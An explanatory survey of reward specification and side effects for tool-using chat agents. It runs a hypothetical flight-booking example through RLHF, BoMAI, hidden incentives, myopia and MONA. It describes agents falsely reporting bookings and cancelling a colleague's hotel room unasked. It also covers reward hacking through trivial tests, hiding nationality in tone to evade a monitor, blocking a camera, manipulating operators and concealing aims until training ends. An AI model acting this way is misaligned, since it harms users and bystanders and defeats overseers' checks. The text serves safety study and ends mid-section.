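# Reward specification and side effects for conversational agents

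## What a conversational agent is rewarded for and how it affects the world

A conversational agent is a program, built on a large language model, that talks with a person and can usually act on that person's behalf. It writes replies and calls tools, which are functions that do things like search for flights, edit files, send messages or spend money. Developers shape its behaviour partly by reinforcement learning, a method in which the program tries things, receives a number called a reward for what it did, and changes to get higher rewards in future. Reward specification is the task of deciding what earns reward.

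A conversational agent's reward covers only what someone has arranged to measure, but a conversation has other consequences. Users form beliefs from it and act on them. Bookings and account balances change, and the plans of people outside the conversation may change too. Such changes are side effects when the task did not require them.

### The flight example

In a hypothetical case, a user has booked a Friday flight and a hotel room for that night. The user has decided to travel a day later and let a colleague have the room, but only the two of them know this. The hotel booking is in the user's name, and the agent's records don't mention the colleague. The user types "move my Friday flight to Saturday". The agent has tools to change flights and to change or cancel hotel bookings, and it might behave in any of four ways.

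| Behaviour | What the agent does with its tools | What it tells the user | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Moves the flight | The flight is now on Saturday; should the Friday room stay booked? | The user keeps the room and the colleague sleeps there |
| Overreaching | Moves the flight and cancels the room | Everything is arranged | The colleague arrives on Friday and has no room |
| False | Nothing | The flight is now on Saturday | The user misses the Friday flight and has no seat on Saturday |
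| Passive | Nothing | Please phone the airline | The flight moves only if the user makes the call |

### States, actions and returns in a chat

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* reduces goal-directed learning to three signals that pass between an agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent. The state is the situation on which the agent bases a choice, the action is that choice, and the reward is the number the environment returns. Training changes the agent's policy, which gives the probability of choosing each possible action in each state.

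Many tasks fall into separate stretches of interaction called episodes, such as one game of chess or one customer's call. The agent learns to maximise the return, a sum of the rewards still to come after time step t:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps ahead counts for 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, of its full value. With γ = 1, every reward in the episode counts in full. With γ = 0, the agent is what the chapter calls "myopic" and pursues only the next reward. The designer chooses how far ahead to count rewards, and the sections "Counting reward only up to the end of the conversation" and "Counting reward over the state of the world" present arguments about that choice.

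*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies these terms to a chat. The state is the conversation text, and the agent observes as much of it as fits in its context window, the text the model can process at once. Each reply by the agent is an action. The user's answer is the environment's response, which moves the conversation to its next state.

The description has to be broader for an agent with tools. *τ-bench* (2024), a test suite in which agents serve simulated customers, keeps its orders and bookings in a database that neither the agent nor the customer can read directly; the agent has to use tool calls. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), a study of that suite, accordingly divides the hidden state into a snapshot of the database and a part for the user, which includes the user's identity and the preferences revealed so far. An action is either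 a tool call or a message. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) uses much the same description for the suite's successor and also places the user's goal in the hidden state, so the policy has to choose actions based only on the interaction history. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

In the flight example, the transcript contains the request and any booking records the agent has looked up. It doesn't include the promise to the colleague, which is part of the world state, meaning everything true of the world at that moment. The careful agent has no more information than the overreaching one, but it asks before acting.

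### How developers train chat models, and what each scorer has to go on

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised November 2026) describes the usual training sequence. A model first learns to continue text from the web, then learns to answer instructions by imitating example replies, and only after that is trained using scores.

The oldest source of scores is the preference label. A person reads a prompt and two candidate replies and marks the better one. The judgement is relative: both replies may be wrong, as Lambert points out, and the label still counts. Developers then fit a reward model to the labels, so that a program can score replies no person has read. The standard version gives each reply a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

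P(reply 1 beats reply 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The chat model then writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. Another term in the objective keeps the chat model close to its starting point, to guard against over-optimising a score that only approximates what people want. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose method became the early standard, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

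In standard RLHF, an episode consists of one prompt and one reply, so nothing the user does afterwards counts toward the reward. The labeller sees the conversation so far, the candidate replies and some written instructions, while the reward model receives only the text. Neither has any record of what happens after the reply.

There is also a subtler gap. Van Roy (2025) observes in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* that people may base their judgements on a state they keep in their own heads, which can differ from the state the agent works with. A labeller who reads "your flight is now on Saturday" may prefer that reply because they picture a moved flight, but the reward model learns to value the sentence.

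The false behaviour can score well because its message may match an honest report word for word. The blog post *Reward Function Design* makes the general point that if a reward depends only on what is visible from outside, a negative reward for lying looks the same as a negative reward for getting caught lying. This applies to any scorer that has only the text. The post also predicts that AI systems trained on such rewards will eventually scheme against the people who run them, but that is a much larger claim and needs more premises.

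A language model can take the labeller's place. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a judge model picks the better of two replies according to written principles. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) prints the instructions for such a judge. The judge receives the complete constitution for Anthropic's model Claude, the prompt and the candidate replies, and must explain in two or three sentences which reply is best. A rubric is more specific, with weighted criteria written for a single prompt. One template in Lambert's book, for science questions, asks for 7 to 20 items, with weights of 1 to 5 for things a good answer contains and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. A judge model grades the items and the training code combines the grades into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge. It also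 depends on what the judge is shown. "Does not claim a change that it did not make" would be a sensible item in a rubric for travel agents, but a judge shown only the final message could not grade it.

Automatic checks don't use a judge. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Agents that use tools are usually graded only at the end of a run, with a single reward covering many steps of tool calls and results. *τ-bench* computes its reward from the final database and the agent's messages to the customer. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) used 50 airline tasks from the successor suite, each with four simulated personas, and counted a run as a success only if its final database exactly matched the one from a reference run. This kind of check would catch the false behaviour, and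 it would also catch the overreaching one if the database it inspects includes the hotel booking. It can't check the user's beliefs, because no database records them.

Developers combine all these methods, and some now combine whole models. Lambert describes recipes in which a developer trains separate specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own field, and then distils them into one model that learns from all of them. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists and Nemotron 3 Ultra more than ten. Judging the reward of an agent built this way may therefore require examining quite a few separate rewards.

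### Two routes into the world

A tool call acts on the world directly. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* formally describes this effect as deterministic in *τ-bench*. The agent calls the function, the database changes, and the agent receives the result.

A message acts through a person, who reads it, forms a belief, decides what to do and does it. No table lists the outcome in advance, so the benchmark has to sample the customer's next words from a second language model that plays the customer. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor suite, also gives the simulated customer tools. In one of its telecom tasks, the customer has no mobile data, and the agent earns its reward if the records on the customer's side show that the data works at the end. The customer carries out some fixes on the agent's instructions. Others need both parties, as when the agent enables roaming on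 the account so that the phone can roam. The suite is useful for showing how to include the user's actions in the problem specification. Because its customers are simulated, it gives no evidence about how real people respond to what an agent tells them.

A conversational agent can cause harm without using a tool. If it falsely tells a user that they have a seat on a flight, the user ends up at the airport without one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) said that systems which only make recommendations to people typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", and contrasted them with machines that directly control, say, an industrial process. That ranking was natural in 2016, but it fits a conversational agent badly.

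The routes also interact. Customers in *τ-bench* cannot see the agent's tool calls or their results, and users of real assistants often can't either, so they rely on the agent's account of what it did. If the overreaching agent cancels the room and reports the cancellation, the user can still book another, but if it says that everything is arranged, the user has no reason to check, and a mistake they could have fixed in five minutes lasts until Friday night.

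That mistake harms the colleague, who was never in the conversation. The agent can harm such people directly, by cancelling their room, or indirectly, by misleading a user who then passes on the wrong information. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) treats avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the economist's term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction. Preference training is weak here because its labels come from hired raters or users, and the colleague is neither.

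### Side effects, and the trouble with listing them

A side effect is a change the agent causes that is not part of the task. The change can be to a booking, a file, a bank balance or what somebody believes. The cancelled room is a side effect, and so is the user's false belief about Saturday, even though no record has changed. The flight that stayed on Friday is a failure to do the task. Other cases are harder to classify, such as a higher fare for the Saturday flight. The request presumably covers some extra payment, but it sets no limit.

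A side effect is not bad by definition. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) uses the phrase "negative side effects" only for undesired ones, and Amodei and colleagues remark that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. They do expect side effects to be bad on average, because the current state of the world tends to reflect what people want, so disrupting it is more likely to make it worse than better.

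Their example, now the standard one, is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and the list of things to protect has no natural end. An objective that mentions one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause a major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task. Likewise, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for moving a flight gets the same reward whether it is careful or overreaches. The designer can add a term for the hotel room, but the airport transfer, the dinner reservation, the seat next to a travelling companion and the expense claim are still unprotected.

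Textbook advice on rewards does not help much with this. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends using reward to convey what the agent should achieve, not how, and warns that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take them and lose the game. The advice works in chess because, as Van Roy explains, the player cares about positions before the end of the game only as a means to winning, so a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 elsewhere is enough. But somebody wants the hotel room for its own sake, not as a means to moving a flight, so a travel agent's reward would have to account separately for each thing people want in this way.

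Artificial intelligence researchers had met a similar explosion decades earlier, in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. If someone paints an object blue and then moves it to the garden, a logical system cannot conclude from these rules alone that the object is still blue, because they do not rule out that moving it changes its colour. The system needs an extra statement for each property that each action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, that comes to almost M × N statements, so an agent with 20 tools and 500 recorded facts would need nearly 10,000.

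Logicians have largely solved this technical problem with a default rule that a property stays the same unless there is evidence that it has changed. The solution does not carry over to rewards, because the rule only predicts what will stay the same. A reward designer has to decide what should stay the same and how heavily to penalize each unwanted change. In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues claim only an intuitive connection between the two problems.

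Philosophers drew a wider question from the frame problem: how to tell which facts are relevant to an action. That question is still in dispute, and it bears more closely on the flight. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, but a robot that reviews only the facts its task mentions will miss this. The hotel room is like the spoon, because moving the flight changes who needs a bed on Friday even though the request doesn't mention beds. However careful the designers were, they could not have listed this colleague in advance. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* likewise concludes that designers of agents in general cannot feasibly anticipate every negative side effect, and adds that such effects occur even when the objective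 is legitimate and matches the user's goals.

One response is to drop the list and penalise the agent for any change, which is the idea behind the impact penalties in "Penalising side effects that nobody listed". The flight example suggests why this is not straightforward. A rule that everything except the flight must stay as it was would save the colleague's room, but it would also keep the airport car on Friday even though the passenger now arrives on Saturday.

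## Counting reward only up to the end of the conversation

A designer who can't list everything an agent should leave alone could count reward only up to the end of the conversation and exclude anything in the outside world, such as hotel rooms and airport cars. The designer would still have to choose between scoring each reply separately and scoring the conversation as a whole.

### Scoring replies and scoring conversations

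Standard RLHF scores one reply at a time, which favours replies that look finished. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated user who wants a Python function that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply supplies complete code that also deletes common words, which the user never asked for. The other first asks about the user's requirements. A judge model that rated only the reply's helpfulness scored the code higher, although it was wrong.

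Wu and colleagues instead score a reply by the conversation it leads to. Their "multiturn-aware reward" for the agent's j-th reply, mⱼ, is

MR(mⱼ) = E[ R\*(whole conversation) | conversation up to and including mⱼ, g ]

Here g is the user's goal, R\* scores a complete conversation, and E is the average over the ways the conversation might continue. That average is estimated from simulations in which a second language model plays the user for up to three more turns. R\* is a measure of task success plus a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a length penalty that grows with the number of tokens (word fragments) up to a maximum of 1. When the simulation ran two or three turns ahead, the clarifying question scored well above the code.

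Wu and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on this reward. Its accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose to 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the same model with a prompt telling it to ask questions, and its pass rate on coding problems rose from 11% to 13%. Interactivity ratings rose much more, but that gain is less informative because the training reward included a judge's rating of interactivity. A study in which 201 people wrote documents with an assistant provides better evidence. They report 17.6% higher satisfaction, and participants spent 10.4% less time than with the original model.

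On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. In the flight example, a reward of this kind could give the careful agent credit for the answer that its question about the Friday room draws out. But someone would have to give the simulated user a colleague and a promise to keep.

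Scoring whole conversations can also reward an agent for prolonging them. In *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) built a planner that predicts how a conversation will develop and picks the reply with the highest expected total reward over the coming turns. One of their two rewards is the number of tokens the user types. They use it as a stand-in for engagement and acknowledge a commercial motive, since many providers charge by the token. In five-turn conversations, simulated users typed about 150 extra tokens with the planner. This reward would score a conversation higher if a traveller had to explain the same request three times than if they got a new flight after one sentence.

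Any reward that adds up scores from every turn has the same problem. Four turns at 0.7 total 2.8, while a single turn at 0.9 that settles the matter totals 0.9. A length penalty like the one in *CollabLLM* counteracts this, and a single rating at the end leaves no per-turn scores to add up.

### The flight example under an end-of-chat rating

Suppose the travel agent's developer chooses the single rating, so the user scores the finished chat from 0 to 1 before anyone travels. In this invented case, the overreaching agent gets 0.9 because the user believes everything is settled, and the false agent gets 0.85 because its message reads like good news. The careful agent gets 0.7 because the user had to answer a question, and the passive agent gets 0.2.

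Many training methods compare each attempt with the average for the same prompt. They make above-average behaviour more likely and below-average behaviour less likely. If the model starts by trying all four behaviours equally often, the comparison looks like this:

| Behaviour | Rating | Against the average of all four (0.66) | Against the average without the passive agent (0.82) |
|---|---|---|---|
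| Overreaching | 0.90 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| False | 0.85 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| Careful | 0.70 | +0.04 | −0.12 |
| Passive | 0.20 | −0.46 | – |

At first the careful behaviour earns slightly more than the average reward, so training makes it a little more common. But training also makes the passive behaviour rare, which raises the average above the careful behaviour's reward, and from then on the careful behaviour becomes less common. That leaves the two harmful behaviours, and overreaching slowly replaces the other because its reward is 0.05 higher. The numbers are made up, but "Scoring effects that pass through the user" presents evidence that real in-chat ratings mislead in this direction.

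### The case for a sealed room

For agents far more capable than a travel assistant, however, there is a serious safety argument for stopping at the end of the conversation. An agent that maximises reward over an unlimited future has a reason to gain control over whatever determines that reward, including the people who give it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI) to remove that reason.

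BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts only by printing a limited amount of text on a screen. The operator types text back and enters rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and every remaining timestep earns 0. A time limit ends the episode if the operator doesn't. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it, and the door then locks again.

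The argument has four steps:

1. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and leaving ends the episode.
3. By then the agent has received all the reward that the episode will ever pay.
4. So no change to the outside world can bring it more of the reward it is maximising.

The first step is a matter of definition. At timestep j of episode i, the agent values its situation at

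V = E[ r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1) | history so far ]

where m is the number of timesteps in an episode. The sum has no discount, so inside the room the agent can plan as far ahead as the episode lasts. It counts as myopic because the sum stops at m − 1, however much reward later episodes might offer.

The four steps describe the room as it is, but the agent acts on what it has learned about the room. Cohen and colleagues point out that two beliefs would fit everything the agent has seen: that the reward is the number the operator types, or that it is the number stored in a particular memory cell of the computer. These numbers are the same as long as nobody interferes with the memory. An agent with the second belief might try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts something that ends with somebody altering the cell. That would be reward tampering,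 which is the subject of "Counting reward over the state of the world".

More data can't separate the two beliefs, so the design relies on the prior, the weight each possible world-model has before the agent has seen anything. Each world-model is a program that predicts observations and rewards. Its working memory is unlimited between episodes but limited to ℓ cells during an episode, and its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ for some β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. A model in which outside events affect the current episode's reward has to track the outside world during the episode, which ought to take extra cells. If the outside world instead stands still until the door opens, the model can leave that computation until after the episode, when memory is unlimited.

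Cohen and colleagues call a world-model "benign" if the reward in it doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards approaches 1. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor.

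The safety theorem needs strong assumptions. The true world-model has to be among the candidates, which requires so many candidates that no real computer could run the algorithm. The computer must be free from tampering. Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign must also use more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues call this last condition the Space Requirements Assumption, and they support it with the finding that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger game environments. They present this as a proof of concept, but modeling a game is very different from modeling the world outside a locked room, which is the case that matters.

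The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe. For the early episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would need much longer to learn enough about the outside to make plans there than to learn that an open door means no more reward. In a later journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), they keep the same four steps and formula, and conclude that the agent "has no incentive to shape the outside world".

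### What the operator carries out of the room

BoMAI is useful only if the operator takes something away from the session. When Cohen presented an early version online in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), several commenters asked what the operator would take away.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the agent would produce answers that look good to a human, which may differ from good answers. Wei Dai, another commenter, gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, saying so would make the operator leave, ending the conversation and the agent's reward, so the agent would answer no.

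Cohen accepted that the agent can only do tasks that an operator can turn into a reward without leaving. The operator can reward an answer for sounding plausible but not, if the question is hard, for being true. He suggested using the agent repeatedly. A cancer researcher could take a proposal away, test it and return with what they had learned, or ask in the next episode why the last proposal would fail. Dai replied that the agent would also choose its criticism to sound good, so the operator would need a criticism of the criticism, and the number of arguments to check would grow exponentially. Cohen conceded the growth but expected operators to get better at dismissing bad reasoning over time.

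Dai also expected the agent to manipulate the operator. He put the chance at over 90% that hypnosis or something like it would be the best way to earn reward, provided that episodes and answers were long enough. He was more worried about a persuasive world view that the operator would want to spread and that would make them feel generous towards the agent. Cohen suggested dividing the room and adding a second operator, who watches the first for signs of manipulation and can only end the episode. He also argued that the agent gains nothing from what the operator does after the episode ends, so it would have no reason to aim for a catastrophe, and something that large is unlikely to happen by accident. Dai countered that a developer who repeatedly blocks one form of manipulation and tries again becomes more likely to stumble on a catastrophic one.

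They left that disagreement open, but Cohen did narrow the claim. In his updated version, he calls the agent "unambitious" instead of "benign", because unambitiousness was what he had formally shown.

The exchange with Dai shows why having no incentive to cause harm is weak protection. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) note in a footnote to *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that removing an incentive for a behaviour doesn't prohibit it, and the behaviour may still occur incidentally. If one answer would earn 0.71 and ruin the operator a week later, and another would earn 0.70 and do no harm, BoMAI gives the first. Cohen and colleagues recognise this when they discuss blackmail. An agent that threatened to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward would have no reason to call off the damage afterwards. They doubt the threat would be credible, because the operator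 could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving the room.

The overreaching travel agent is just as indifferent to the colleague's lost room.

### Why deployed assistants break the seal

The second of the four steps doesn't hold for an assistant with tools, because it can change the outside world during the conversation and the results can come back in time to affect the rating. For example, a travel assistant could write to a hotel, invent a medical condition to get the user a better room, and announce the upgrade before the user rates the chat. Training on that rating would then reinforce deceiving the hotel, even with reward counted only up to the end of the conversation.

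Users also come back. That alone doesn't defeat the argument, since operators also return to the sealed room and BoMAI learns from earlier episodes. The problem arises when a developer selects among agents by their results over many conversations. The developer might train the next model on logged chats and their ratings, or run several versions of an assistant for a month and keep the one with the best scores. A version that has made its users easier to please then has an advantage, even if it was never rewarded for doing so within a single conversation.

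Krueger and colleagues studied this possibility in recommendation systems in 2020. A system that predicts what people will click can improve its accuracy by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. They call the incentive to change the audience "hidden" when the learning algorithm behaves as if the incentive weren't there. A system that optimises only the current step usually behaves this way, because its objective doesn't include the later benefit.

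They built a simple test for it in which an agent plays repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting earns more reward now, while cooperating raises the reward in the next round. With the discount rate γ set to 0, the agent should always defect, and ordinary learning algorithms generally did. They then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. The reward stayed the same, but agents now often cooperated with their future selves. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also sometimes failed the test without population-based training.

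In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with population-based selection shifted users' interests earlier, faster and further than recommenders trained without it. This shows that an outer round of selection can bring out an incentive that the reward itself leaves out. It doesn't show how large the effect would be among real readers, because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations change people's interests. Their countermeasure was to rotate the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed in one copy long enough to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. For an assistant, the equivalent might be to keep any one version from serving the same users for long, which would be awkward to do in a product that remembers its users.

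### Does a trained model stop at the end of the episode?

Krueger and colleagues were concerned with what training selects for. What a trained model pursues is a separate question, because a model trained on short-term reward need not have short-term aims. The forum post *Open Problems with Myopia* calls training on short-term reward "myopic training" and having short-term aims "myopic cognition", and tests the difference with a button. Pressing it gives a reward of +1 in this episode and −10 in the next. A myopic reward-maximiser should press it. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for reward later, which the post treats as a model of deception, in which an agent behaves well during training to be free later.

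Even an agent that cares only about the present might refrain from pressing the button. It could reason that its predecessors think as it does, so its own refraining is good evidence that its predecessor refrained too. If they all press, each gets +1 and inherits −10, for a total of −9, and if they all refrain, each gets 0. Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. Suppose pressing reduces reward by 10 for every agent after step 1,000. An agent that sees more than a 10% chance of being one of those later agents does better, by its own short-sighted standard, if it refrains. Both cases require unusual reasoning, and the post reports no experiment in which a model reasons in either way.

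By 2026 the discussion had moved to large language models that might come to pursue reward for its own sake. Such a model could pursue reward only in the current episode, or also in later episodes and for other copies of itself. One reason to expect the broader aim is that both text about AI and the training that gives a model a stable character tend to treat all copies of a model as one thing. If training episodes never affect one another, a model with the broader aim earns the same reward as one with the narrower aim, so training does not correct it.

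When episodes interact, a coding agent that aims for reward beyond its own episode might neglect its task to help another copy. It would then get a lower score, and training should narrow its aim to the current episode. A model that understood this process might hide its wider aim until training was over. A commenter under *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly expects standard training, which reinforces individual actions, to work against cooperation between copies, but expects selection among whole models to encourage some of it, citing the work of Krueger and colleagues. There is little experimental evidence on any of this so far. A designer who ends the reward at the end of the chat therefore determines what training rewards, but can't assume that the resulting model cares about nothing later.

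### Short optimisation with an overseer's foresight

All the rewards so far that stop early share a practical drawback: the agent has no reason to take a step whose benefit comes later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the span to a single step and get the foresight from an overseer. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In situation s, the two kinds of agent choose the action a that maximises:

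- Ordinary reinforcement learning: r(s, a) + expected later rewards
- MONA: rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The term rᴵ is the immediate reward. The approval term rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a model or a research team, but its estimate must not depend on the action's actual consequences.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score it doesn't deserve through two or more steps that work only in combination. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the later reward reinforces the earlier step that made it possible, but under MONA it doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state and current scores, but not later ones. The current scores include the overseer's approval, so the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer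 about the step it is taking.

They compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same feedback at each step. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The test-writing score checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. This model earned a higher measured reward than the one trained with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

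In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality 100%. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone, making the same finances sound worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model got roughly the best score possible without nationality, and swapping the labels did not affect its performance.

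The third environment is a small grid on which an agent is supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera's view can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the published data, that a neural-network agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it cheated 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

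Those results depend on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten text. The model again encoded nationality in the text, because wording that swayed the copy now earned approval directly. They rank ways of producing approval by how heavily they rely on outcomes. An overseer's own prediction is near the safe end, while playing out the task with an AI in a simulator is close to ordinary reinforcement learning. The multiturn-aware reward in *CollabLLM* resembles the simulator method. It scores each reply by simulating the rest of the conversation with the same agent, so a reply that sets up a later trick can still be rewarded.

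A perfect overseer isn't available outside a grid world, so Heath replaced it with trained classifiers that estimate how likely an action is to lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the failure to too little training. Too little training also makes the absence of cheating weak evidence, since an agent that can barely push one block into a hole is unlikely to have learned to cheat, which requires pushing two.

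MONA also reduces performance when nothing is wrong with the reward. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved it, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. They advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025 because they thought people could still detect and patch reward hacks before the hacks did catastrophic harm. That premise needs rechecking for each stronger generation of models. They also describe a compromise that optimises over a few steps. In the grid world, optimising over more steps tended to improve performance but made cheating more common.

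For the travel agent, each message or tool call could be one step. Suppose the agent learned to switch off the airline's confirmation emails and then announce a flight change it hadn't made. A rating at the end of the chat would reinforce both steps, because the first hides the second. Under MONA, switching off the emails would need approval by itself, and an overseer would see no reason to give it. The overseer might also refuse to approve cancelling the hotel room because the user asked only about a flight, even without knowing that the colleague exists.

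The false message is harder to prevent because it takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix single-step hacks, such as sycophancy, where a model tells users what they already believe. An overseer who can't see the airline's records will approve the message "your flight is now on Saturday."

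## Counting reward over the state of the world

The overreaching travel agent gets a high rating because the user rates the chat before the colleague turns up at the hotel. A designer could instead wait and base the agent's reward on what has changed in the world.

Suppose the conversation ends at time T, and let s(T+h) be the world state h hours later. The designer chooses a horizon H, the last hour that counts, and a function r that assigns a number to each world state. The reward is either the value at the horizon, r(s(T+H)), or the discounted sum of the hourly values from r(s(T+1)) to r(s(T+H)).

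*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls a reward of this kind "consequentialist", meaning that it gives the same outcome the same score however the agent brought it about. The paper contrasts this with "deontological" objectives, which judge the actions themselves, as when a developer trains a model to imitate what people do. Scoring outcomes is attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer, for example, without knowing how to do it.

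Counting reward over the state of the world is attractive for a conversational agent because harm outside the chat can then lower the score. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes an assistant whose calculation ends when a dissatisfied user leaves. Over a short horizon, the assistant picks an answer that might seriously harm the user, because nothing after the user leaves counts against it, even though the harm continues. A reward over later world states includes that harm in the assistant's total, provided that r measures it and that it is a feature of the world state. "Penalising side effects that nobody listed" includes an argument against the second condition.

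### The flight example under a goal-only check

Suppose a program queries the airline's records an hour after the chat and asks one question: is the flight on Saturday?

| Behaviour | Reward | Against the average of all four (0.5) | Colleague's room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | +0.5 | Kept |
| Overreaching | 1 | +0.5 | Cancelled |
| False | 0 | −0.5 | Kept |
| Passive | 0 | −0.5 | Kept |

The false agent, which earned 0.85 from the user's rating, now earns nothing, as it would under the final-state checks described earlier. But the careful and overreaching agents earn the same reward. Once training has made the other two behaviours rare, these two both score the average, and the updates no longer favour either. How often the trained agent cancels the room then depends on how often it did so before, and on chance. Even a small penalty on conversation length would make the updates favour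 overreaching, because the careful agent's question adds a turn.

The time of the check also matters. If the program checked on Friday evening instead, the passive agent would earn 1 whenever the user had phoned the airline in the meantime, so the reward would partly measure the user's diligence.

The check also rewards a means as if it were the end. A traveller wants to be somewhere on Saturday, and the ticket only helps with that. Van Roy uses a three-state example to show how badly this confusion can turn out. An agent waits in a common state, passes through a waypoint with reward −1, reaches a goal with reward M, and returns to the common state. If M = 20 and the average wait is 100 steps, a full circuit takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or roughly 0.19 per step. If the designer changes the waypoint's reward to 1 because it leads to the goal, staying there forever earns 1 per step,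 while completing circuits earns about 0.21. The agent therefore stays at the waypoint, and its true return is −1 per step, the worst any policy could achieve.

Learned rewards can go wrong in the same way. Van Roy recounts an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which people compared clips of play and researchers fitted a reward to their choices. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People presumably preferred clips in which the player got closer to the key, and the trained agent stopped at the top of the ladder.

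### Features that the reward leaves out

The hotel room is an omitted feature, meaning that the user values it but the reward doesn't include it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to such features when an agent optimises without limit.

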